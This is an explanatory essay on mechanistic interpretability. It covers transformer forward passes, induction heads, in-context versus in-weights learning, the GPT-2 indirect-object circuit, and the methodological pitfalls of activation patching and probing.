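# Decision-relevant computation in a language model's forward pass, and what its weights can reveal about it

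## What a forward pass computes, what it leaves behind, and three meanings of "no trace"

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. The model's weights, also called parameters, are numbers learned in training and stored in the model file; a large model has hundreds of billions or more. Its activations are temporary numbers that the computer calculates from the weights and the text each time the model runs, so different texts give different activations.

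*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a model's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the contents of the computer's memory while that program runs. Someone who has the program but has never watched it run may know a good deal about it and still be unable to say what it will do on a given occasion. A similar worry arises for language models. A model makes a policy-like choice when it produces one answer or action rather than another depending on the situation described in the prompt. Much of the computation behind that choice happens in activations that soon disappear, so the worry is that such choices leave "no trace in the stored weights". That phrase conflates three separate questions, two of which are easy to answer once the mechanics of a single run are clear.

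### One pass through a transformer

A forward pass is one run of the network over a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table of weights. This vector begins the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream is the running sum of the original vector and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing of its own. It has hundreds of entries per position in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

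Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it twice. First, many attention heads run in parallel, each copying information from earlier token positions to the current one. Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position independently. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 such layers.

Attention is the part that matters most for what follows, because it is where the content of the prompt gets mixed into the calculation. At every position a head multiplies the incoming vector x by three weight matrices to get a query (q = W_Q x), a key (k = W_K x) and a value (v = W_V x). Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, set out the rest in three steps:

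1. The head compares the current query with every key so far by a dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. This gives one score per position.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive coefficients α that sum to one, with higher scores taking larger shares.
3. The head outputs the average of the values under those coefficients, α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_t v_t.

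The three matrices are in the model file and are the same for every prompt. The model computes the coefficients only when it processes a particular text, so they are not in the file.

After the last layer, a weight matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, reports that the stream encodes little beyond the current token's identity at the first layer, and that by the last layer it encodes the prediction in a form that a single matrix multiplication can extract.

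Elhage and colleagues also consider a model with no layers, just the first table and the last matrix. It can predict the next token only from the current one, because using earlier tokens requires attention. It can still learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and anyone can compute that association by multiplying the two matrices, without a prompt. This is the simplest form of in-weights learning, behaviour that rests on associations stored during training.

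A forward pass outputs a probability for each possible next token. A separate sampling procedure then picks one token, which is added to the text before the next pass begins. Serving software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

### What remains afterwards

After the answer is complete, the text remains if somebody logs it. The key-value cache may also remain for a while, because providers reuse it when a later request begins with the same words. OpenAI keeps cached entries on its newer models for at least 30 minutes by default, or at least 12 hours at a higher price, and on older models for up to 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide, entries last five minutes, renewed at each use, or one hour at extra cost, and are deleted promptly after they expire. The cache saves time, but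 it holds only numbers that the weights and the text already determine.

The weights come out of the run as they went in. Some newer designs are exceptions. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model that goes on training while it reads. In its simplest version the model predicts each token of the prompt, measures its error ℓ, and adjusts its weights W a little to reduce that error:

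W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

Here η sets the size of the adjustment and ∇ℓ gives its direction. The full version adjusts the weights about once every thousand tokens, and only in the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers. In such a model, the content of the prompt ends up in the weights, at least in the working copy that handles that text. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) brings a similar mechanism to existing language models by letting one matrix in the MLP blocks change during use.

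"Stored weights" refers to the weights in the model file, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. The word "weights" can mislead because it sometimes has a broader meaning. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) distinguishes slow weights, which training sets, from fast weights, which the network generates from its input and uses as short-term memory. In this broader sense, a transformer with linear attention also has weights that change with its input.

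### Three questions in one phrase

In one sense, "no trace" means that a forward pass leaves the weights unchanged. This is true of a standard model, but it does not imply that the model's outputs are unpredictable. A pocket calculator's circuitry is also the same after a sum as before it, and its answers can still be predicted.

A model's choice of token depends on its weights, the prompt and, usually, chance. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), most modern serving software adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The software generates the noise from a number called the seed and scales it by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero there is no noise, so the software always picks the most probable token.

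The weights, input and seed together determine the choice, apart from rounding. Karvonen and colleagues use this to check whether a provider has run the model it advertises. A verifier runs the prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass and obtains the activations and scores at every position. With the same seed, over 98% of the verifier's tokens match the provider's exactly.

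The remaining mismatches come from computer arithmetic. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum, and the order depends on how many users' requests the server processes together. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answered the same request about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the engineers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 responses were identical.

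Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, looked for the same effect inside three smaller models. In two of them, using 32-bit arithmetic, changing the number of requests left at least 99.9% of the activation vectors at the end of the prompt identical to the last bit. In a coarser 16-bit format, the activations changed by around 1%, and by the twentieth generated token a quarter of the paired runs were producing different tokens. So a rounding difference can occasionally change the outcome of a close choice, but it is hard to see how it could conceal one, since the activations on the same text stay nearly the same.

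Anyone who has the weights and the complete input can therefore recompute every activation. The visible conversation is not always the complete input. OpenAI, for example, places a hidden system message before whatever the customer sends. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs, the routing can also depend on other users' requests in the same batch.

**Can someone with only the weights work out the choice, or the rule that links situations to choices?** This question, weight-only recovery, is the only one of the three that is open. Without a prompt there is no particular choice to recover, so the realistic goal is to recover the rule for what the model will do in a given kind of situation.

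There are too many possible prompts to run a model on all of them and record the results. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, prompts of just ten tokens, and running them at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but Olah, who was once drawn to the idea of running only the sensible ones, now thinks that even those vary along far too many dimensions.

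The alternative is to read the weights as a programmer reads code. Olah is optimistic about this, arguing that the weights are a finite description of everything the model does and that people come to understand enormous compiled programs without trying every input. This seems right in principle, but it is unclear whether anyone can read a large language model this way. Olah also says that the meaning of a weight depends on the activations it connects. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that one matrix can usually be broken into parts in many ways, with nothing in the weights to show which parts the model really uses. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read the raw weights of other networks, but those networks had about 2,000 parameters, and the Qwen model in the Feynman test has over a hundred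 million times as many.

### A lookup small enough to do by hand

A single attention head is enough to show how a choice can depend on the prompt while a rule stays in the weights. Suppose the prompt lays down that red means go and blue means stop. The head stores one entry for each statement. Red gets the key (1,0) and the value +1, for go. Blue gets the key (0,1) and the value −1, for stop. The prompt then mentions a red light, and the current position produces the query (1,0). (The current position would also store an entry of its own, which the example leaves out.)

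The query's dot product with red's key is 1, and with blue's key it is 0. If the head uses these scores directly as coefficients, as linear forms of attention do, its output is

1 × (+1) + 0 × (−1) = +1,

which means go. Now rewrite the prompt so that red means stop and blue means go. The keys stay where they are and the two values trade places. The same query gives 1 × (−1) + 0 × (+1) = −1, which means stop. Nobody has touched W_Q, W_K or W_V.

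Ordinary softmax attention mixes the two values. Scores of 1 and 0 become coefficients of about 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is +0.46 for the original prompt and −0.46 for the rewritten one. Keys and queries with larger magnitudes reduce the mixing. With scores of 10 and 0, the output is within 0.0001 of +1 or −1.

Someone who had only the three matrices could work out that the head returns whatever value the prompt has attached to the matching label, a general rule that covers both prompts, but not that red leads to go, because that fact was never in the weights. This is a small example of in-context learning, in which a model adapts to rules or examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. These weights are much easier to interpret than a real model's because the entries of the keys are labelled "red" and "blue", whereas many individual neurons in a trained network have no single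 meaning that a person can name.

The head outputs no record of how it got from red to go, but its matrices contain the lookup. Many full-sized models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning before the answer. A step's absence from that passage doesn't show that the step left no trace in the weights, because the weights can still contain the machinery that produces it. In one demonstration in *Verbalizable Representations*, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect. Their readout of the activations included the words "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The weights produced those activations from the prompt. Whether anyone could have predicted them from the weights alone is again the question of recovery.

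### Reading activations and intervening on them

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some piece of information out of activations, such as whether a statement is true. It can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it, which *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) gives as the reason to turn to interventions. In the traffic-light head, for example, the value stored for blue perfectly predicts the answer about red across the two prompts, since it is −1 when the answer is go and +1 when the answer is stop. A probe on the blue entry would score 100%, even though the entry has no effect on the answer because blue's coefficient is zero.

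Ablation, activation patching and steering all change something inside the run and measure what happens to the output, so they can provide causal evidence.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero, to see what the model can no longer do. Setting red's value to zero makes the head output 0, which is neither go nor stop, while setting blue's value to zero changes nothing.

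Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching one from another run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual arrangement: a clean input on which the behaviour occurs, a corrupted input on which it does not, and a transplant from the clean run into the corrupted one to see whether the behaviour comes back. A common score is

(patched output − corrupted output) / (clean output − corrupted output),

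which is 0 if the transplant does nothing and 1 if it restores the behaviour in full. Let the original traffic-light prompt be the clean one, with output +1, and the rewritten prompt the corrupted one, with output −1. Moving red's value across turns the output back to +1, a score of 1. Moving blue's value across leaves it at −1, a score of 0. The probe could not tell the two entries apart in this way.

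A high score is evidence about only one component, one pair of prompts and one measure of success. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns against treating it as a complete explanation of the model's algorithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining patching with ablation, fresh prompts, and control patches of unrelated activations. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) includes a simpler check that the procedure reproduces the original probability exactly when it patches nothing.

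Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour in a particular way. Adding +2 to the head's output changes the answer from stop to go. This shows that the direction can control the answer, but the causal evidence is limited because the model's activations may never vary along that direction in ordinary use.

All four methods start from a run on a prompt that a researcher has picked. Kabra and colleagues call activation-based methods reactive because a behaviour that appears only on a rare input will not show up in the activations until somebody tries that input.

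## Induction heads: a copying rule in the weights, applied to content in the prompt

Trained transformers develop something close to the traffic-light lookup on their own. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the prompt. If a story introduces Mirel Tosk and "Mirel" appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that "Tosk" comes next. This works even if the name never occurred in training, because the head supplies only the copying rule.

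### Two heads and a mark

When a prompt has the form A B C … A, where each letter stands for a token, the model uses two heads in different layers to predict that B comes next.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head gives most of its attention to the position just before the current one, and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at B's position now holds two facts: the token here is B, and the token before it was A.
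2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the final A. It computes its keys from the part of the stream that the previous-token head wrote to, so each key describes the token *before* that position. B's key matches the query, and the head attends there.
3. The value at B's position carries B's own identity. The head copies it to the end of the prompt, which raises the score of B as the next token.

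If the prompt is instead A C B … A, the mark "A came before" is at C's position, and the same weights predict C. If A has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing.

A single head can't find the B that followed an earlier A and copy it when A appears again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that a head scores a position using only what is stored there and at the current position. Whether to copy B depends on a third position, the first A, so an earlier head has to bring that information to B.

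### Reading the rule from the matrices

A head's query and key matrices control where it attends. Its value matrix separately controls what it passes on, together with an output matrix, W_O, that writes the result back into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues multiply each pair together:

W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V

In the first layer of an attention-only model, which has no MLPs, these products can be expressed in terms of tokens. Let W_E be the matrix of token vectors and W_U the unembedding matrix. Ignoring position, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E shows how strongly each token attends to each other token, and W_U W_OV W_E shows how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. Computing these two tables doesn't require a prompt, but with a vocabulary of 50,000, each has about 2.5 billion entries.

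The tables explain most of a one-layer model's behaviour, including some of its mistakes. For example, one head may learn both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Because the head stores where to attend separately from what to predict, it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights.

An induction head needs a longer product that passes through both heads:

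W_Eᵀ W_QK(induction) W_OV(previous-token) W_E

This table compares the current token with the token before each earlier position. If the account above is right, its entries should be large where the two tokens are the same, and the induction head's output table should map each token to itself.

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to check billions of entries at once. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M if Mv = λv, meaning that M only scales v, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue. In an output table, a positive λ roughly means that a group of tokens raises its own scores. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but every induction head in the two-layer model had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues in both tables. The researchers had first noticed these heads because of their strong connection to the previous-token head, but the test wasn't circular,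 because a strong connection can also be negative. The test shows copying only on average, since a matrix with all-positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

This is close to the best that weight-reading can do, and Olsson and colleagues compare it to a programmer identifying an algorithm in source code. Even here, the researchers also used activations. They looked at where the heads attended in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, and they ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary facts about language don't help predict the next token. These observations helped suggest the hypothesis that the researchers then confirmed by reading the weights.

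The model was also very small. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that they could not yet reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They also saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 use a different mechanism, which copies forward the *position* of the earlier A and shifts it by one. Someone searching the weights only for the first mechanism could miss these heads.

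### How much in-context learning depends on them

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They studied 34 models throughout training and measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

In every model with more than one layer, the improvement appeared abruptly. It rose from under 0.15 to around 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the same window in which induction heads formed. One-layer models, which can't form these heads, never improved much. The researchers then changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, which made a previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, even one-layer models learned from context.

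The strongest evidence came from small attention-only models, where ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" treats the ablation evidence as only suggestive for small models with MLPs, and it reports no ablations on the full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. The evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models was correlational. Some heads in the largest model copied random sequences and also did more abstract things. One attended from a word to the matching place in a translation. Another attended to earlier lines built on the same template, with about 65% of its attention on the correct ones.

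Later work suggests that the proposal was too broad, partly because "in-context learning" can mean either better prediction later in a text, as above, or few-shot learning, where the model has to solve a new problem after seeing solved examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested both in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs compactly encode the task that the examples demonstrate.

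Few heads were in the top 2% for both behaviours, and in seven of the models none were. But the two scores were correlated, and a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Simply ablating induction heads would therefore also remove some of the function-vector mechanism. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated the highest-scoring heads of one kind, except those in the top 2% for the other, by replacing each head's output with its average. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten solved examples in each prompt.

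In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced it much more, and the gap grew with model size. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although that difference shrank with scale. So the 2022 result holds up reasonably well for the quantity it measured, but much less well for few-shot learning.

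The two kinds of head may still be related. In seven models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt found none that later became induction heads. They suggest that learning induction helps a model develop the later mechanism. This seems plausible, but they did not train a model without induction heads to see whether function-vector heads would still form.

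### Harder patterns

Simple copying fails when a token has had several different successors. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan et al., 2025) uses sequences with this problem. Eight random tokens are put in four different orders to make four blocks, and each block is repeated eight times, with the repeats shuffled. A token's successor depends on the block, so the model has to work out which block it is in. In a harder version, the blocks themselves form larger repeating blocks.

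Three Qwen2.5 models learned to predict both kinds of sequence. When the researchers set the output of all induction heads to zero, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had small or negligible effects. These results are consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's, because copying should matter most on repeated random tokens. Saanum and colleagues also removed every induction head, including any that might have had another function.

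Some of the induction heads, mostly in later layers, learned over the course of the prompt to attend to successors from the right kind of block. They depended on earlier heads that carry information about preceding tokens forward. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers ablated one of these earlier heads. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the ones from the right block. A test in ordinary language gave a similar result. After a passage about San Antonio and San Francisco, with a cue pointing to the Alamo, a later induction head attended more to "Antonio", while an early one attended about equally to both.

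Heads that carry context forward may also be relevant to experiments by Park and colleagues, to which Saanum and colleagues relate their findings. In these experiments, a language model reads a sequence generated from a hidden structure, such as a grid, and its activations come to mirror that structure. The model can infer the structure only from the prompt. The mirroring alone does not show that the model builds a map and consults it to choose the next word.

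If the prompt lists words in the order of a walk across the grid, each word follows one of its neighbours, and a previous-token head adds some of that neighbour's identity to the word's position. Over many steps, the average activation for a word would include some of the identity of every word next to it, making the averages for adjacent words similar. A plot of those averages could then resemble the grid even if the model used nothing more than ordinary induction to choose its next word. Like a probe, the plot alone can't show whether the model uses the grid-like arrangement to make that choice. Testing this would require an intervention that disturbs the arrangement while leaving the copying heads intact.

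### A strong signature is weak evidence of reliance

Researchers usually find induction heads by giving a model repeated random tokens and scoring how strongly each head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) asked whether a high score means that the model depends on the head. They trained models of three sizes on natural text, and others with the same amount of computation but with short copying exercises mixed in, where 20 random tokens were followed by the same 20 again. They then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, or an equal number of random heads, and measured the change in few-shot performance on a set of simple tasks.

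| Model size (parameters) | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | Copying exercises: induction heads removed | Copying exercises: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At the two smaller model sizes, the exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers, but removing these heads hurt performance less than removing induction heads from the models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that the exercises produced redundant heads, and that training can make a mechanism visible without making the model rely on it.

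The numbers support this conclusion less firmly than its wording suggests. Relative to the random control, the order is reversed at 0.5 billion parameters, with a gap of 10.4 percentage points for natural text and 14.1 with the exercises. At 1 billion, the natural-text model had the earlier and higher induction peaks as well as the larger drop, so the model with the stronger signature also showed the greater reliance. Only the smallest size is left to support the conclusion, and there removing random heads from the natural-text model *improved* its score by 17%, which suggests a lot of noise.

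*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the same point. It compares a standard 36-layer model with two variants trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The "grown" model started with four layers and gained more during training by duplicating blocks of them, and the "looped" model ran one block of layers twice in each forward pass. After training, the looped model's induction scores were close to the standard model's. But when the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, sparing the top function-vector heads, the looped model's few-shot performance and later-token prediction both fell further than the standard model's. The grown model also relied on these heads more than the standard model did.

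In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads, as Yin and Steinhardt had found, but the size of the difference depended on how the model got its layers. In the grown model, the twelve strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original four-layer network, ten of them from just two. Similar heads recurred at regular intervals through the grown model's layers, but not through the standard model's.

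### The same answer from the prompt or from the weights

Training can also change which source of information a model relies on. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, showed this with small transformers that label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images and a ninth without a label. In every input, some of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and each character kept the same label throughout training. A model could therefore answer by copying the label from the prompt or by memorising each character's label (in-weights learning).

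Both strategies give the right answer on the training data, so the researchers tested them separately. They tested for in-context learning by assigning new labels at random in every prompt, and for in-weights learning by leaving the matching character out of the prompt.

In-context learning appeared first and then faded, while in-weights learning slowly rose and the training error kept falling. Earlier work had stopped at 500,000 training steps, before in-context learning peaked, so it missed the decline in this setting. Penalising large weights kept in-context learning from fading for as long as training ran. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that in-weights learning eventually replaces in-context learning because attention never matches an example in the prompt quite perfectly.

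*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2025) reproduced the change in a two-layer attention-only model, small enough to analyze in detail. In its most revealing test, the prompt swapped labels the model had learned in training. Suppose one character always had label 24 in training and another always had 25, and the prompt now pairs the first with 25 and the second with 24. A model that follows the prompt labels the first character 25, and one that follows its stored associations labels it 24. The model mostly followed the prompt early in training and the stored associations at the end.

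Even then, the model still used the prompt. Its final strategy was a hybrid in which the weights stored the link between character and label, but the model could use that link only if the right label appeared somewhere in the prompt. When the prompt paired the right label with the wrong character, accuracy was 98.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the label was missing, accuracy was barely better than chance.

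The change took place almost entirely in the first layer. Its heads switched from attending to the previous token, as in an ordinary induction circuit, to attending to the current token. The second-layer heads went on copying labels much as before. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the model, behaviour hardly changed, except in versions from the initial phase of training. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the strategy stopped changing.

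The strategies also helped each other. A model trained only on data that required reading the prompt made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when given second-layer weights from a model that had settled on the hybrid. In-context learning then lasted if the example in the prompt was the exact image the question asked about, which made matching easier. That result also held in a larger, 12-layer model.

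It isn't clear how far this applies to language models, which do both kinds of learning at once. The 2023 paper suggests that the many rare words in natural language may delay the decline. Architecture also affects the balance. On a similar image task, Kapl and colleagues found that grown and looped models kept more in-context learning than a standard model of the same depth but did worse when relying on their weights alone.

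Someone with only the weights of Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model could have predicted that the model would respond to a repeated token by outputting whatever token followed it last time, but not which token that would be in a particular prompt. For the labelling model, they would have needed to read both layers, because the second looks much the same whether the answer comes from the prompt or from memory. The prediction is much harder to make for the larger language models. Yin and Steinhardt, Saanum and colleagues, and Kapl and colleagues all located their induction heads by running the models on repeated random tokens, and needed ablations to find out how much those heads mattered.

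## The circuit that picks a name in GPT-2, and what activation patching can prove

Removing a head shows whether a model depends on it, but not what information the head supplies. Activation patching can help identify that information, because a researcher can change one detail of the prompt and hold everything else fixed. The standard example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

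Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out much of how GPT-2 small picks the name. The model, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and about 124 million parameters. They measured its preference by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" (its score before softmax) minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

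The model assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on the same task is only about 80%, presumably because some third word can be more probable than either name.

### Moving one head's output between two prompts

The sentence above is the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so that Mary gives the drink and the right answer is "John". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses pairs of this kind. The patch copies one component's output from the clean run into the corrupted run, as with the traffic-light head.

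Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is +3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, and that moving one head's output across raises it to −1.4. The share restored is

(−1.4 − (−3.5)) / (3.5 − (−3.5)) = 2.1 / 7 = 0.3.

Patching the head restores 30% of the difference, although the model still makes "John" about four times as likely as the correct name. A measure that counted only right answers would score this patch zero.

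A head can affect the answer directly or by changing what later heads do, and ordinary patching measures both effects together. To separate them, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which holds all other heads at their original outputs so the change reaches only a chosen destination. They started from the output, found the heads that affect it directly, then found the heads that affect those, and so on back through the network.

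### Twenty-six heads

The circuit has 26 attention heads, which together find the names, rule out the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first, which gives a similar signal |
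| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to the same name and lower its score |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

Later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the repeated name. Induction heads normally copy whatever followed a token last time, but the word that followed "John" was "went", which is no use at the end of this sentence.

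Wang and colleagues tested the name movers with a method close to reading weights. They took the vector at a name's position just after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's output matrices and the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was there over 95% of the time for the three name movers and less than 20% of the time for an average head.

The four S-inhibition heads output two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for its identity. Patching in outputs from altered sentences can reverse either signal separately. Reversing the identity signal reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing the position signal reduced it to −0.99. Reversing both reduced it to −3.16, so the logit for "John" exceeded the logit for "Mary" by almost as much as it had previously fallen short.

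### Faithful, but not complete

Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit was faithful, meaning that it could do the task by itself. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average over sentences with three unrelated names, and the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. This test is fairly weak, since a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads scored about as well.

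Completeness is more demanding. If the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task, the two should perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal opened a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is missing some of the components the model uses. The study also left the MLPs largely unexplained, even though the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

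Wang and colleagues used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John, whose name was already repeated, had no such effect. They admit that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit, but the result is still some evidence that they had identified the right procedure.

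### The comparison determines what a patch can find

Zhang and Nanda tried to find the same heads with simple patching. They detected only one of the three name movers when they corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John", as above. When they instead replaced the first two names with random ones, almost every version of the method detected all three.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the choice of prompts matters because a patch only detects components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark. Patching between English and Italian versions of the first prompt finds components that handle the language, and could miss the ones that recall the city.

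An older method corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to a token's vector. This seems worse because it also disrupts the heads under study. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference when Zhang and Nanda swapped names, but only about half of it when they added noise.

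Zhang and Nanda also advise against using probability to measure a patch's success, because it can hide components that push against the right answer. In their corrupted runs the original name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and one of the two negative name movers went undetected. They prefer the logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda, but it can give a high score to a patch that only damages the model. In the invented example, a patch that left both names equally likely would move the logit difference from −3.5 to 0 and score 0.5, higher than the head that carried information. Checking the two names' logits separately would expose the problem.

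The direction of the patch also matters. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. If the right answer requires two activations, A and B, then restoring A alone doesn't fix the answer, but corrupting A alone makes it wrong. If either activation is enough, restoring A fixes the answer, and corrupting A alone has no effect on it.

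Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, turn this into a quantity they call the interaction:

interaction = (loss from breaking A) − (gain from restoring A).

If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the interaction is +1 when the model needs both components and −1 when either one is enough. In GPT-2 small, patching in the two directions ranked the heads similarly when the corrupted prompt swapped the names (a correlation of 0.92), but much less similarly when it used three new names (0.51). In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three new names was only 0.15.

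Because components interact, the effects of separate patches also may not sum to the effect of applying them together. In GPT-2 small, ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference less than ablating only the 26 in the circuit.

### Switching on a dormant direction

Researchers often patch only one direction within an activation to find out which part of it carries some piece of information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such patching can produce an effect through a route the model wasn't using.

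A two-number activation shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number differs between the prompts, but no later part of the network uses it. The second number could change the answer, but it is always zero on these prompts. The clean activation is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (−1, 0). Patching the whole activation doesn't change the answer, because the second number stays at zero.

Now patch only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The clean activation has a component of 1/√2 along v and the corrupted one has −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 · v = (1, 1). The result is

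(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, a value that neither prompt produces, and the answer changes. The patch has combined an unused signal with a dormant control, so v only appears to encode the difference between the prompts.

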